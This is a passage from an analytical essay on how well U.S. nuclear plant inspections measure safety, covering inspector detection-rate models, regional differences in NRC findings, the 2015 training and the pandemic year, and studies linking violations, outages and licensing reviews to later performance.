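This number stops changing once inspectors remove as many violations as staff add, which happens when S = n/p. With four new violations per period and a detection rate of 50%, it settles at eight. Inspectors find four of the eight, four remain, and staff add another four.

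Now the detection rate falls to 25%, perhaps because an experienced inspector leaves, while staff go on committing four violations per period.

| Inspection | Violations present | Violations the inspector finds | Violations left behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last one at 50% detection | 8 | 4 | 4 |
| 1st at 25% | 8 | 2 | 6 |
| 2nd | 10 | 2.5 | 7.5 |
| 3rd | 11.5 | 2.9 | 8.6 |
| 5th | 13.5 | 3.4 | 10.1 |
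| 9th | 15.2 | 3.8 | 11.4 |
| Eventually | 16 | 4 | 12 |

The number of findings halves at first and then climbs back to its original level, while the number of hidden violations doubles. The plant never improves, though someone who looked only at the number of findings might conclude that it had improved briefly and then returned to normal. Findings recover because the weaker inspector has more violations to find. The shortfall in findings (2 at the first inspection, 1.5 at the second, and so on) adds up to 8, which equals the increase in hidden violations.

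Violations also last longer when inspectors miss more of them. If the share of violations that inspectors find at each inspection falls from 50% to 25%, the average violation lasts until the fourth inspection instead of the second, and the share that escapes five inspections in a row rises from about 3% to 24%. This matters for defects like the corrosion at Davis-Besse, which become more dangerous the longer they remain.

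Better inspection produces the opposite pattern. If the detection rate at this plant rose back from 25% to 50%, inspectors would find eight violations at the next visit, then six, then five, before the number settled at four again. The initial jump would make the plant look much less safe, even though it was starting to become safer.

In this model, if new violations follow a Poisson distribution and detection is steady, findings will average four per inspection and vary in the same way whether inspectors find 50% of violations or 10%. The plant would have 8 hidden violations in the first case and 40 in the second, but a researcher couldn't tell the two cases apart even with decades of steady counts.

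A change of inspector is much more informative. In the table, findings fall to 2 and then rise to 2.5, which closes a quarter of the gap between 2 and 4, and that quarter is the new inspector's detection rate. In principle, then, we can use persistence to find the absolute detection rate, which we can't do by comparing two inspectors' average counts. But real counts are so noisy that we would need many plants with a change of inspector to see such a small rise.

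The calculation also assumes that violations end only when an inspector finds them. If the licensee's staff fix half of the missed violations before the next inspection, the plant starts with about 5.3 violations rather than 8. When detection falls from 50% to 25%, findings drop from 2.7 to 1.3 and then recover only to 1.6, while hidden violations rise by just 20%, to 6.4. The speed of the recovery then depends on the licensee's repairs as well as the inspector's skill. A weak inspector therefore adds far fewer hidden violations at a plant whose staff find and fix their own problems.

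Persistence can distort comparisons between inspectors, too. If inspector A finds 60% of violations and inspector B finds 30%, and they take turns inspecting a plant with four new violations per period, A will find about 5.7 per visit and B about 2.3. B seems 41% as effective as A instead of 50%, because B leaves more violations for A to find than A leaves for B.

It can also look like deterrence. Suppose eight violations exist and an inspector finds six of them rather than the usual four. If the plant fixes those six and its staff commit the usual four new ones, six will exist at the next visit, and an inspector who finds half will record three instead of four. The staff committed as many new violations as before, but a researcher might conclude that the thorough inspection had made them more careful.

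### Undetected violations and abnormal occurrences

Licensees must correct the violations that inspectors find, so the violations that cause accidents may be mostly those that inspectors missed. Feinstein studied whether the estimated number of undetected violations was related to abnormal occurrences, the significant incidents that the NRC reports to Congress.

In a Poisson model, the expected number of undetected violations is λ(1 − p), where λ is the average number of violations and p is the detection rate. This estimate does not depend on how many violations the inspector found on that visit. If similar plants average six violations and the inspector usually finds half, the estimate is three undetected violations, whether the inspector reported one or five. If the inspector usually finds 20%, the estimate is 4.8. The estimate is higher for plants with traits associated with noncompliance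 and for inspectors with low detection rates.

Nichols and colleagues report that intense enforcement was associated with more safety incidents in Feinstein's models. They treat violations as a sign of how strictly the NRC enforced its rules, and they expected enforcement to make companies correct their problems and so have fewer incidents later. On that reading, Feinstein's result seems to be evidence against enforcement. But if violations are a sign of a plant's condition, the result means only that plants with more problems also had more incidents, as one would expect.

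On either reading, the link probably depends on very few events. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission reported five abnormal occurrences to Congress for July to September 1989, only one of them at a nuclear power plant. Nichols and colleagues had performance data for 104 plants that year. If one occurrence per quarter was typical, a group of 17 plants would have had about two every three years. With so few occurrences, one bad year at a single plant could change the result.

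Even a strong correlation would not show that undetected violations cause abnormal occurrences. Poor management or a reactor's design may lead to more of both. The correlation could also arise because the NRC sends special teams after an unusual event, and they may find violations that routine inspectors had missed for years. Comparing the same plant across different years would be more convincing. If a plant had more abnormal occurrences in the years when it happened to have a weak inspector, its design and general management could not easily explain the difference.

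### From detection rates to the effect of inspection

Even with a perfectly accurate detection rate, the NRC could not predict the effect of changing the amount of inspection. Suppose an inspector spends 100 hours at a plant and finds 40% of the violations there. If this inspector checks equipment in no particular order, halving the hours should halve the detection rate to 20%. But an inspector who starts with the most suspicious equipment might still find 32% in half the time. Feinstein's method would give both inspectors a rate of 40% for the full 100 hours, because it measures what they found in the time they had.

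The difference would be large for the plant. If four new violations occur per period and each lasts until an inspector finds it, a detection rate of 40% means that ten exist before each visit. After the cut, this would rise to 20 with the first inspector but only to 12.5 with the second. Staff might also take less care when they see inspectors less often. If they committed five new violations per period instead of four, the second inspector's plant would have nearly 16. To predict the effect of a cut, the NRC would need to know how detection changes with inspection hours and how staff respond. It could learn both only by observing what happens when the hours change for reasons unrelated to the plant's condition.

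Feinstein's numbers are also hard to apply today because the data are old. The inspections took place before 1989, under a system that graded violations on five severity levels, and long before the NRC overhauled its oversight in 2000, which GAO describes as a response to weaknesses in the earlier system. An inspector who found 10% of violations then might find more with today's risk-based sampling, or might notice the same problems as a stronger colleague but screen out more of them as minor.

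## How recorded findings vary with the inspector, the region and the year

In 2000, the NRC replaced the oversight system that Feinstein studied, partly because critics called it inconsistent and highly subjective, as King recounts. Under the new system, a plant's record still depended heavily on its location. From 2000 to 2012, the average reactor in the West had 2.7 times as many low-level findings as the average reactor in the Southeast, although NRC staff spent only 17% more hours inspecting it.

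### Four regional offices

The NRC runs most of its inspections from four regional offices. In a 2013 study, GAO compared the offices' records of safety findings from 2000 to 2012 at 104 reactors at 65 plants. GAO also interviewed officials from every region and visited five plants.

GAO sorted the findings into two groups, low-level and escalated. Low-level findings are Green findings and Severity Level IV violations, the lowest grade above minor in traditional enforcement. Escalated findings are everything more serious and made up about 2% of the total.

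| | Region I (Northeast) | Region II (Southeast) | Region III (Midwest) | Region IV (West) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reactors | 26 | 33 | 24 | 21 |
| Low-level findings | 2,518 | 1,885 | 3,148 | 3,225 |
| Low-level findings per reactor | 96.8 | 57.1 | 131.2 | 153.6 |
| Inspection hours per reactor | 21,600 | 16,100 | 21,100 | 18,900 |
| Low-level findings per 1,000 hours | 4.5 | 3.5 | 6.2 | 8.1 |
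| Escalated findings per reactor | 2.1 | 1.9 | 3.9 | 2.2 |
| Share of reactors in a fleet (several plants under one licensee) | 62% | 94% | 71% | 24% |

NRC officials suggested that regions with more inspection hours would find more problems, but hours explain little of the gap between Region II and Region IV. If Region II had inspected each reactor for as long as Region IV did, with its own hourly rate of findings unchanged, it would have recorded about 67 low-level findings per reactor, compared with Region IV's 154.

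GAO put the gap in findings per hour at more than 3.5 times, which is too high because GAO divided findings by hours and then again by the number of reactors. The second division makes a region with many reactors appear to find less. Dividing only by hours gives a gap of 2.3 times. Counting by plant rather than by reactor also narrows the gap a little, since reactors on one site share staff and procedures and Region II has more reactors per site. Region II had about 105 low-level findings per plant and Region IV about 230.

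Region IV had only 13% more escalated findings per reactor than Region II. The counts are small (46 and 64), so the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from about 23% fewer to 65% more, but a ratio of 2.7 is very unlikely. Region III, however, had more than three times as many Severity Level III violations as other regions. Escalated findings also get much closer review. Headquarters staff help to assess them, and a headquarters director must approve any enforcement action.

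Some NRC officials, including resident inspectors in Region IV, told GAO that the region pursued low-level findings more aggressively than the others. They also said that some branch chiefs, the managers who supervise inspectors, interpreted the criteria for a more-than-minor problem differently. Regions could combine several problems into one finding or split one problem into several findings. An internal NRC review in 2006 had concluded that every region followed the guidance but had its own culture.

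These habits affected licensees. If four findings at a plant in one year had the same kind of underlying cause, such as a particular type of human error, the NRC could open a "substantive cross-cutting issue", which meant more work for the licensee and more oversight. Between 2001 and 2012 the NRC did this at 39% of the plants in Region II, 86% in Region IV and 94% in Region III.

### Could the plants explain the gap?

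NRC officials also told GAO that differences between the plants could explain the regional gap in findings. They said that low-level findings become more common as reactors age, but Region IV, which had more findings, had younger reactors. Its reactors had run for an average of 28.3 years, compared with 33.4 in Region II. The officials also said that troubled plants attract more scrutiny, but reactors in the two regions had spent almost the same time under increased oversight, about 11 quarters each. GAO had no data to test a third explanation, poor maintenance, although resident inspectors at one plant with many findings blamed managers who had put off repairs for years to save money.

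Fleet membership is the most promising of these explanations. Plants in a fleet can share information, and their licensee often makes every plant fix a problem that the NRC found at one of them. If the regional offices were identical and only fleet membership mattered, matching the totals for Regions II and IV would require about 49 low-level findings per fleet reactor over the 13 years and about 186 per independent reactor. At those rates, Region I would have had 102 findings per reactor, close to the actual 97, but Region III would have had only 89, well below the actual 131.

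Escalated findings fit this explanation less well. The same calculation gives independent reactors only about 20% more of them than fleet reactors, so independent plants would need to have almost four times as many small problems as fleet plants but a similar number of serious ones. That is possible if sharing procedures mainly prevents small errors. A simpler explanation is that the regions differed in how readily they looked for small problems and wrote them up.

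Comparing plants within one company would be a better test. Entergy ran all five fleet reactors in Region IV and also had plants in Regions I and III. If its Region IV plants had far more low-level findings than its others, the difference could not be due to ownership.

GAO recommended that the NRC analyse the causes of the regional differences. The NRC agreed but objected that GAO's repeated references to professional judgement made NRC oversight sound more subjective than it was. According to GAO's later update, the NRC then ran a tabletop exercise in which staff from headquarters and all four regions identified performance deficiencies and rated their significance. Because the exercise was done on paper, differences between plants could not explain differences in the results. The NRC's *Analysis of the Causes of the Regional Differences* (2015) confirmed that the regions applied some of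 the guidance differently.

NRC staff saw no link between inspectors' experience and the regional differences, but found that regions had not always shared the results of their training, according to the agency's blog post *Improving Our Aim for Consistent Reactor Oversight* (2015), reposted by Michele Kearney's Nuclear Wire. The Union of Concerned Scientists (2015), an advocacy group that often criticises the NRC, compared the agency's oversight to grading standardised tests with different answer keys.

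Because a tabletop exercise gives staff the problems to classify, it can't test how many they would notice while walking through a plant. The NRC had come closer to testing this in 2009, when it sent inspectors from other regions to join team inspections, but officials told GAO that the sample was too small to support conclusions about the whole agency. A larger trial, in which inspectors from two regions separately examined the same plants, could have measured differences in detection directly.

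### The same pattern in the 1970s and 1980s

Region IV stood out long before the current oversight system. The Transactional Records Access Clearinghouse (TRAC), a research group at Syracuse University, compiled the NRC's inspection files in *Inspections, Violations, and Penalties* (Long, Maurer and Burnham, 1992). The compilation covers 130 reactors from 1975 to August 1989, with nearly 50,000 inspections and about 27,000 violations. The NRC had five regions then, and the far western plants belonged to Region V.

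In 1988, 48% of inspections at operating reactors in Region IV found a violation, compared with 29% nationwide. But over the 1980s only 4% of the violations it cited were serious, compared with 10% in neighbouring Region V, and its rate of serious violations per plant was below average. One NRC official called Region IV's staff "nit pickers". GAO's figures from two decades later show a similar combination of many small findings and an ordinary number of serious ones.

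Region V's inspectors spent the most time at each operating plant, 67 forty-hour weeks a year, and cited the fewest violations, 13 a year. Region II's inspectors spent 52 weeks and cited 22 violations.

Region II had the highest rate of violations in the TRAC data and later the lowest rate of low-level findings in the GAO data, although nearly all of its reactors were the same. Counts from the two oversight systems aren't comparable, but a region's rank within each system is still informative. Either Region II's plants improved much more than plants in other regions, or the office changed what it looked for and recorded.

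Trends over time are just as hard to interpret. Between 1976 and 1988, inspection time per operating reactor rose from 21 weeks a year to 75, while violations fell from 23 to 13. Violations per week of inspection fell from about 1.1 to 0.17. Plants may have become much safer after Three Mile Island, and the extra inspection may have helped by deterring violations or clearing a backlog. Inspectors may also have spent the additional weeks on work that rarely produces a citation. They could decline to cite a problem that the company had found and corrected itself, so part of the decline may reflect violations that went uncited.

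Long and colleagues expected that if the NRC concentrated on problem plants, inspection time would be closely related to serious violations. Across reactors, the two shared less than 1% of their variation. That could mean that the NRC did little targeting, or that extra inspection at problem plants prevented enough violations to make them look ordinary. The compilers warned that violation rates reflect the behaviour of inspectors as well as companies.

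### Retraining the inspectors

The gap between regions peaked in 2013, the year of GAO's study. In 2015 the NRC gave its inspectors guidance and training on distinguishing minor from more-than-minor problems. According to King, green findings began to fall that year and the regions' totals moved closer together. King calls the training one of many reasons for the decline.

Most of the change in the number of recorded findings came from those that inspectors identified. These fell steeply from 2015 to 2020 and rose again from 2021 to 2024, while self-revealing findings changed much less.

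The training is useful evidence because it changed the inspectors but not the plants. If Region IV's plants had simply been worse, a course on the threshold should not have brought their totals closer to those of other regions. But other factors could also have narrowed the gap. A gap measured from its peak often shrinks without any intervention. Four reactors closed in 2013, including two at San Onofre in Region IV. Fewer companies now hold the licences, so we would expect some convergence under the fleet explanation too.

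The NRC also revised its process for imposing new requirements on existing plants in 2017, and in 2019 it rewrote the worked examples that inspectors used to decide whether a problem was minor. Both changes could lower the number of findings even if nothing changed at the plants, but neither explains why findings rose after 2020, since King mentions no reversal of either.

Fading memory of the training may explain part of the rise. The NRC held the training only once, and King notes that its effect weakens as trained inspectors leave. The written guidance left newcomers plenty of room for judgement. In its examples of minor issues, the NRC said that a problem could be more than minor even if the equipment still worked, and that the examples were not meant to make the decision completely mechanical. Inconsistent screening came up repeatedly as a concern in surveys and evaluations between 2015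 and 2023, and in February 2026 King recommended a new threshold partly for that reason.

Plants in Region IV can still have long records. The Union of Concerned Scientists ranked plants by their findings from 2022 to 2024, counting each greater-than-Green finding as five Green ones. River Bend in Louisiana ranked first among plants with one reactor, with 60 Green findings and two White. Grand Gulf in Mississippi came next. Both plants are in Region IV, are run by Entergy and have the same type of boiling water reactor, so the ranking can't separate the effects of region, owner and design. River Bend's two White findings had to pass the closer review, which suggests that at least some of its findings reflected real problems and not just local inspectors' readiness to record them.

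### The pandemic year

Green findings were lowest in 2020, which King attributes to the pandemic's effect on inspections. Starting that April, resident inspectors went to their plants only once every three days, and the agency put off all on-site baseline inspections by regional and headquarters staff, according to the NRC's *Final Report for the Follow-on Review of the Lessons Learned, Best Practices* (2022). Regional visits began again after late May as local conditions allowed. The NRC did not order a return to normal on-site presence until November 2021.

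The NRC's time records barely show this disruption. The NRC Office of the Inspector General's *Audit of the NRC's Pandemic Oversight of Nuclear Power Plants* (2021) found that inspectors charged a similar number of hours in 2020 as in 2018. They worked many of the 2020 hours at home, where they read plant data and engineering drawings and joined meetings remotely. Some regional inspectors asked resident inspectors to look at equipment for them. The total counts remote and on-site hours equally.

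The number of samples inspectors completed is not much more informative. The NRC (2021) reported that its staff had completed more than the minimum number nationwide. But the agency had lowered its target for the year from the usual number to the minimum, so inspectors could exceed the target while completing fewer samples than usual.

Most of the unfinished inspections involved refuelling outages, when a reactor is shut down for new fuel and much of its maintenance. An inspector who missed an outage could not do the inspection later in the year. Inspectors left at least one procedure incomplete at eight sites in Region III and five in Region II, so the pandemic could also have distorted comparisons between regions.

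Some of the drop in findings may reflect a real drop in violations. Licensees rearranged their work to keep people apart, and the NRC let some postpone activities that its rules normally require. Less work gives staff fewer chances to make a mistake, and a postponed test is not a violation if the licensee has an exemption. The Inspector General recommended a more detailed assessment because the NRC's early reviews had not fully examined the drawbacks of the new methods, including their possible effect on inspection results. The NRC's 2022 review reported broad agreement, inside and outside the agency, that in-person inspection remained the most effective method for most tasks.

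Hours can therefore be a misleading measure of inspection. That year, inspectors charged about as many hours as before but recorded fewer findings, and a researcher with only those two numbers would probably conclude that the plants had improved.

### What self-revealing findings can show

Self-revealing findings are a partial check on whether a change in recorded findings reflects a change in the plants or in the inspections, because they come to light whether or not an inspector is on site. If the share of violations that come to light this way stays steady, the number of self-revealing findings will rise and fall with the number of violations.

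Suppose a group of plants has 100 self-revealing findings and 400 inspector-identified findings in one year, and 80 and 160 respectively five years later. The drop in self-revealing findings suggests that violations fell by 20%, which alone would have reduced the inspectors' findings to 320. They recorded only 160, so the share of violations they recorded must have halved.

In symbols, let λ be the number of violations, s the probability that a violation reveals itself, and q the probability that an inspector finds it and writes it up. Then:

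self-revealing findings = λs, and inspector-identified findings = λq

Dividing the second by the first cancels λ and gives q/s. If s stays the same, any change in the ratio comes from a change in q. The record shows the relative change in q but not its actual values, as with two inspectors who rotate over the same plants.

According to King, the NRC's self-revealing Green findings fell by 25% to 50% over about 20 years, depending on the years compared. Inspector-identified findings swung much more sharply within a decade. Plant conditions are unlikely to have caused such different movements, so most of the swing after 2015 probably came from changes in inspection.

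The comparison can't show whether inspectors noticed fewer problems or wrote up fewer of those they noticed, because q combines the two. The 2015 training should have mainly affected what they wrote up, while the pandemic should have mainly affected what they noticed. The difference matters for safety because a licensee must correct a minor violation that an inspector points out, even if the inspector doesn't write it up, while a violation nobody has noticed stays uncorrected.

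Later self-revealing findings may help show whether inspectors are missing more defects or only recording fewer of them. Some missed defects will eventually disrupt a plant, so if inspectors are missing more, self-revealing findings should rise after a delay. A change in recording alone should not cause that rise. From 2015 to 2020 self-revealing findings seem to have declined gradually, which fits a change in recording better than a large loss of detection. After 2020, the recovery from the pandemic makes any delayed rise hard to recognise.

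The method also fails if s changes. King credits licensees with removing single-point vulnerabilities, parts whose failure could disrupt a plant on its own. Once such a part has a backup, a worker's mistake that disables it can have no visible effect. The number of self-revealing findings would then fall even if staff committed as many violations as before.

Latent defects are the biggest problem in comparing inspectors' findings with self-revealing ones, because they seldom reveal themselves before an emergency. A half-closed valve on a standby pump may show up at the next test, but an error in the calculation of how much water the pump must deliver could stay hidden for decades. Suppose a plant has 100 violations affecting equipment in daily use and 100 latent ones, and inspectors find 30% of each, or 60 in all. If better maintenance then halves only the first group, self-revealing findings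 also halve, while inspectors still find 30% of each group, or 45 in all. The ratio of inspectors' findings to self-revealing ones rises by 50%, which would wrongly suggest that inspectors had become 50% more effective.

Inspectors could miss an increase in latent defects altogether if they weren't looking in the right place. The corrosion at Davis-Besse grew for years before anyone discovered it, and until then it added nothing to either count.

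## Do violations and enforcement predict later plant performance?

Researchers can also follow the same plants over several years and compare violations in one period with scrams, outages and reported events in the next. If enforcement makes plants safer, the later figures should improve.

A plant with many violations might perform worse afterwards because it is probably in poor condition, or better because the licensee must correct the violations. These two effects can cancel out, so violations may seem unrelated to later scrams even where enforcement has worked.

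### Past performance and regression to the mean

In the late 1980s the NRC hired management researchers to look for early signs of trouble at nuclear plants. In their 1992 draft, Nichols and colleagues tried to predict plant performance in 1987 and 1988 from data for 1985 and 1986. The possible predictors included major violations, the NRC's own ratings of plants, company profits and operating costs. The measures of performance were scrams, significant events, radiation exposure, hours of operation, and how often safety systems started up or failed.

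The best predictors differed by outcome, but the most consistent was the plant's earlier record on the same measure. The researchers also warned that industry-wide patterns could not show when an individual plant would run into problems.

This suggests that plants differ in lasting ways, but it doesn't show whether a plant keeps having scrams because of its managers, its design, its age or something else. Including past performance in a model can also hide a benefit of inspection. If years of close inspection had already reduced a plant's scrams by 1986, the model would attribute its low number in 1987 to its good record.

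Plants also tend to improve after a bad year and get worse after a good one, even when nothing about them has changed. Suppose 50 plants average two scrams a year and another 50 average four, and each plant's yearly number varies around its average by chance, following a Poisson distribution. Grouping the plants by their results in the first year gives:

| Scrams in year 1 | Number of plants | Average in year 1 | Average in year 2 |
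|---|---|---|---|
| None | about 8 | 0 | 2.2 |
| Six or more | about 12 | 6.9 | 3.9 |
| All plants | 100 | 3.0 | 3.0 |

Scrams at the worst plants fall by 44%. If the NRC had sent a special team to each of them after the first year, the teams would seem to have caused the drop even if they had done nothing. This effect is called regression to the mean. The plants with the most scrams in any year include many that were unlucky, and most of those will have better luck the next year.

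The worst plants still have more scrams than average in the second year, because most of them belong to the group that averages four. Past performance can therefore predict later performance well, even though much of the improvement after a bad year is due to chance.

To find out whether the teams helped, a researcher would need to compare the plants they visited with plants that had an equally bad year but received no team. Few such plants exist, because the NRC targets its teams at plants that have had bad years.

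### Major violations and the scrams that followed

In an earlier report from the same research programme, *Organization and Safety in Nuclear Power Plants* (1990), Marcus, Nichols and colleagues tested directly whether plants improve after major violations. They proposed that a major violation leads managers to recognise a problem and correct it if the company can afford to. The researchers had no data on the corrections. They counted major violations, which averaged about one per plant a year, and looked at whether performance improved.

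The violations dated from 1981 to 1985, and the outcomes were quarterly averages from April 1985 to March 1987. The analysis covered 48 plants for scrams and 67 for most other outcomes. It adjusted for each plant's region, reactor supplier, age, size and number of previously reported events, and for the owning company's profits, debts and number of plants.

The table shows the estimated change in each outcome for one additional major violation in a given year. Changes in the outage rate are in percentage points.

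| Year of the violation | Scrams per quarter | Hours of operation per quarter | Outage rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1985 | −0.167 | −138 | +5.7 |
| 1984 | −0.060 | −100 | +3.9 |
| 1983 | +0.004 | −63 | +2.1 |
| 1982 | +0.023 | −26 | +0.2 |
| 1981 | −0.001 | +12 | −1.6 |

Plants with more major violations in 1984 and 1985 had significantly fewer scrams. Regression to the mean can't explain this, because it brings poor plants back towards the average but not past it. Targeting can't easily explain it either. If the NRC found more violations at troubled plants because it inspected them more, we would expect plants with more violations to have more scrams.

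A simpler explanation is that these plants ran less, since a reactor that is already shut down can't scram. The average plant had 0.94 scrams and 1,459 hours of operation per quarter. An extra violation in 1984 was associated with 6% fewer scrams but also 7% fewer hours, so the number of scrams per hour hardly changed. An extra violation in 1985 was associated with 18% fewer scrams and 9% fewer hours, or about 9% fewer scrams per hour. These per-hour figures are rough because the samples for scrams and hours were different. Marcus and colleagues suggested that plants might have had fewer scrams because managers cut back operations while they dealt with the violation.

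The 1985 result is also harder to interpret because the periods overlap. Some of the scrams happened before some of the violations, and a serious event early in 1985 could have led to both a violation and a long shutdown.

The researchers saw a sign of long-term learning in the result for 1981, when more violations went with a lower outage rate four to six years later. But their method required the effects for the five years to follow a smooth curve, to avoid estimating too many numbers from so few plants. For the outage rate, that curve was a straight line falling by 1.8 points with each earlier year, so the negative figure for 1981 may be a product of the straight line and not a sign of learning.

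They found a similar delay for licensee event reports. Plants that reported more events in 1984 had more scrams in 1985–87, while those that reported more in 1982 had fewer. The researchers concluded that plants took two to three years to learn from these events. However, the NRC changed the reporting rules in 1984, so the earlier and later counts measure different things. The average number of reports per plant fell from 55 in 1983 to 25 in 1984.

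Safety system failures are the most relevant outcome for the half-closed valve on a standby pump, and the number of major violations had no significant relation to them. In their later work, Nichols and colleagues charted the predicted effect of major violations on safety system failures and start-ups, but not on scrams. The outcomes linked to violations seem to have changed when the researchers used different years and a different model, so it is hard to rely on any one link.

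The number of violations also depended on the inspectors. Marcus and colleagues acknowledged that regions and inspectors might apply different standards, and they adjusted for region. This adjustment doesn't account for differences between inspectors within a region, which Feinstein's work suggests were large.

Violations predicted the NRC's own ratings much better. Each major violation in 1985 was associated with a rating 0.47 points worse that year, when the average was 8.2. That isn't good evidence that either measure reflects safety, because the same officials issued the violations and assigned the ratings.

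The report also examined whether plants gained efficiency at the expense of safety. Its two measures of efficiency, hours of operation and the outage rate, were generally unrelated to its five safety indicators, except that plants with more hours of operation had somewhat fewer safety system failures (a correlation of −0.29). With about 70 plants, however, a correlation weaker than about 0.23 would not have been statistically significant, so the analysis could have missed a modest trade-off.

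### Unplanned outages after Three Mile Island

The strongest evidence of improvement comes from a period when inspection increased across the industry. *Learning by Accident?* (David, Maude-Griffin and Rothwell, 1996) examines 47 plants before and after the 1979 Three Mile Island accident. The sample includes every American plant above 200 megawatts in commercial operation before 1976.

They analysed 5,349 periods of continuous operation between 1976 and 1991. Some ended in a planned outage, usually for refuelling or maintenance, and others in an unplanned one. About 70% of the unplanned outages began with a scram. They used a proportional hazards model, which estimates how likely a running reactor is to have an unplanned outage at any moment, given how long it has been running. They adjusted for the time since the last refuelling, the length of the previous outage and whether the plant was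 in its first year.

The model measures risk while a reactor is running, so a plant doesn't look safer just for spending more time shut down. This avoids the main problem with the scram results of Marcus and colleagues.

Compared with 1976–79, the average risk was 20% lower in 1980–85 (margin of error 13% to 27%) and 49% lower in 1986–91 (44% to 54%). Of the 47 plants, 27 improved significantly over the whole period and none got significantly worse.

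Inspectors' judgement has little influence on unplanned outages, but outages are an incomplete measure of safety. Three Mile Island 1 was the plant with the lowest risk of an unplanned outage before its sister reactor, Three Mile Island 2, melted down. Unit 1 had the same valve flaw that played a major part in the accident, but the flaw hadn't caused frequent outages.

After the accident, the NRC and the industry both made reducing scrams an explicit goal, so companies may have improved more on this measure than on less visible ones. Some also installed better instruments, which prevented unnecessary scrams. David and colleagues count this as a safety gain because a scram stresses equipment, but fewer unnecessary scrams don't mean that the plant had fewer underlying faults.

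The plants with the highest initial risk had the largest reductions. Of the 15 worst plants, 12 improved significantly, compared with three of the 15 best. The researchers considered regression to the mean as an explanation but rejected it because the best plants had remained stable rather than getting worse.

That argument doesn't account for the drop in average risk. If the reforms had halved the risk at every plant while the best plants also moved back towards the average, the two changes could have cancelled out and made the best plants look stable.

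The contrast is also smaller in proportional terms. By the estimates for individual plants, risk fell by an average of about 58% among the worst 15 and 40% among the best 15. A rough calculation from the margins of error suggests that regression to the mean could explain about half of this gap. Regression to the mean can't explain the drop in the overall average, because the researchers didn't choose the plants for having just had a bad few years.

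So the industry really did have fewer unplanned outages. It is much harder to say how much of the improvement came from inspection. Long and colleagues' figures show that inspection time per operating reactor more than tripled between 1976 and 1988, but a great deal else changed at the same time:

- **Training.** The number of training staff in the industry grew eightfold between 1979 and 1989. Companies had 12 full-scale control room simulators in 1979 and 71 by 1988.
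- **Redesign.** The NRC's plan after the accident called for changes to control rooms to make operator errors less likely, and companies also improved their instruments and maintenance.
- **Industry self-policing.** Companies set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which evaluated plants, accredited training and shared lessons from events. Every company running or building a nuclear plant had joined by the end of 1980, and the institute had more than 400 employees by 1985.
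- **Money.** State commissions, which regulate electricity prices, increasingly refused to let companies recover operating costs from customers, according to Rust and Rothwell (1995), in *Optimal Response to Shift in Regulatory Regime*. Companies also had their own reasons to avoid outages. At the 27 plants that improved significantly, smaller losses from unplanned outages saved about $48 million a year in replacement power.

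These changes affected the whole industry, so no group of plants had more inspection without the other changes. If training alone had halved the risk of an unplanned outage, the results could have looked the same.

Plants usually improve fastest when they are new, but risk at these plants fell faster after 1985, when they were entering their second decade or well into it. David and colleagues reasonably take this as a sign that the reforms helped, since many of the reforms took years to complete. But the timing fits training and redesign as well as it fits inspection, so it doesn't show which of them reduced the risk.

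The study may also miss one of the strongest effects of enforcement. In the late 1980s, closer monitoring by the NRC led to multi-year shutdowns at plants it considered unsafe. A long shutdown prevents accidents in the reactor while it lasts, but a measure of risk during operation doesn't count this benefit. The measure can also understate a plant's risk if the plant was shut down during what would have been its worst years. Browns Ferry 1 in Alabama had the fourth-highest risk before the accident but didn't run from 1986 to 1991, so it has no estimate for the later period.

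### Longer licensing reviews and fewer reported events

Regulators also review a reactor before they allow it to operate. Benson (2022), in *Splitting the Uranium Triangle*, asked whether reactors with longer reviews were safer once running. The study covered 115 reactors from 1984 to 2020 and counted each reactor's licensee event reports by month.

A 1% longer review for the operating licence was associated with about 0.4% fewer reports. Benson illustrated this by comparing reviews before and after a 1971 court ruling that required broader environmental reviews. The average wait was 21 months for reactors licensed before the ruling and 82 months for those whose companies applied after it. A difference that large would correspond to 42% fewer reports, with a margin of error from about a quarter to more than half.

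Benson adjusted for the year and month, the reactor's age, size and ownership type, its state's politics, the experience of the companies that designed and built it, and the number of reports from similar reactors and from other reactors on the same site. Because of the adjustment for age, the estimate mainly reflects differences between reactors built around the same time, so applying it to the change before and after 1971 involves some extrapolation. With other sets of controls, the effect of a 1% longer review ranged from 0.27% to 0.51% fewer reports.

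The data include more than 45,000 monthly observations, but each reactor had only one operating-licence review, so the evidence on review length comes from 115 cases. Regression to the mean isn't a concern here, because the reviews ended before the reactors started operating and so couldn't have been a response to a bad year.

However, the length of a review is only a rough measure of scrutiny, because companies were usually still building the plant while the review was under way. For example, the two reactors at Watts Bar in Tennessee waited exceptionally long for their licences because the owner had suspended construction. When Benson also adjusted for construction time and cost, the estimate stayed at 0.40% but became less certain, with a range of 0.13% to 0.66%.

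Regulators may also have spent longer on weaker applications. Those reactors would probably have had more events later, which would hide some of the benefit of a longer review. Benson suggests this as a reason why the number of amendments to a reactor's safety analysis had no clear relation to later reports, since regulators often requested amendments when they found the analysis inadequate. The length of the construction permit review and the state government's involvement in licensing also had no clear relation to later reports.

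The outcome depends on what licensees notice and report, and not directly on inspectors. A demanding review could have improved a company's reporting as well as its plant, which would hide some of the benefit.

The report counts may be inaccurate. Benson found about five reports per reactor per month in the mid-1980s, roughly twice as many as Marcus and colleagues recorded for 1984 and 1985. One possible reason is that Benson counted entries in the NRC's online library, which may list some reports more than once. If any duplicates were spread evenly across reactors, they wouldn't affect the estimate much, because it comes from comparing reactors in the same year.

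Benson doesn't claim that longer reviews caused the lower number of reports. If they did, it was probably because regulators used the review to set better operating limits and procedures for each plant. That benefit could last for decades, whereas a resident inspector has to keep finding new violations as they arise.

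## Natural experiments on ownership and outside monitoring at nuclear plants

The reforms after Three Mile Island reached the whole American industry at once, so researchers can't separate their effects. A natural experiment can get around this problem. It is an event outside researchers' control that changes conditions at some plants but not others, for reasons unrelated to the plants' safety. The unaffected plants then show roughly what would have happened at the affected ones without the change.

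Economists have studied two natural experiments at nuclear plants. In the United States, about half of all reactors changed owners when electricity markets opened to competition. In France, errors in local governments' budget forecasts partly determined how much money local monitoring groups received. Neither changed the hours government inspectors spent at a plant, so both provide only indirect evidence about inspection.

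### Reactors sold to independent producers

Starting in the late 1990s, many American utilities sold their reactors to independent power producers. A regulated utility charges prices based largely on its costs, while an independent producer sells at the market price and keeps the profit. Some policymakers feared that the new owners would ignore safety.

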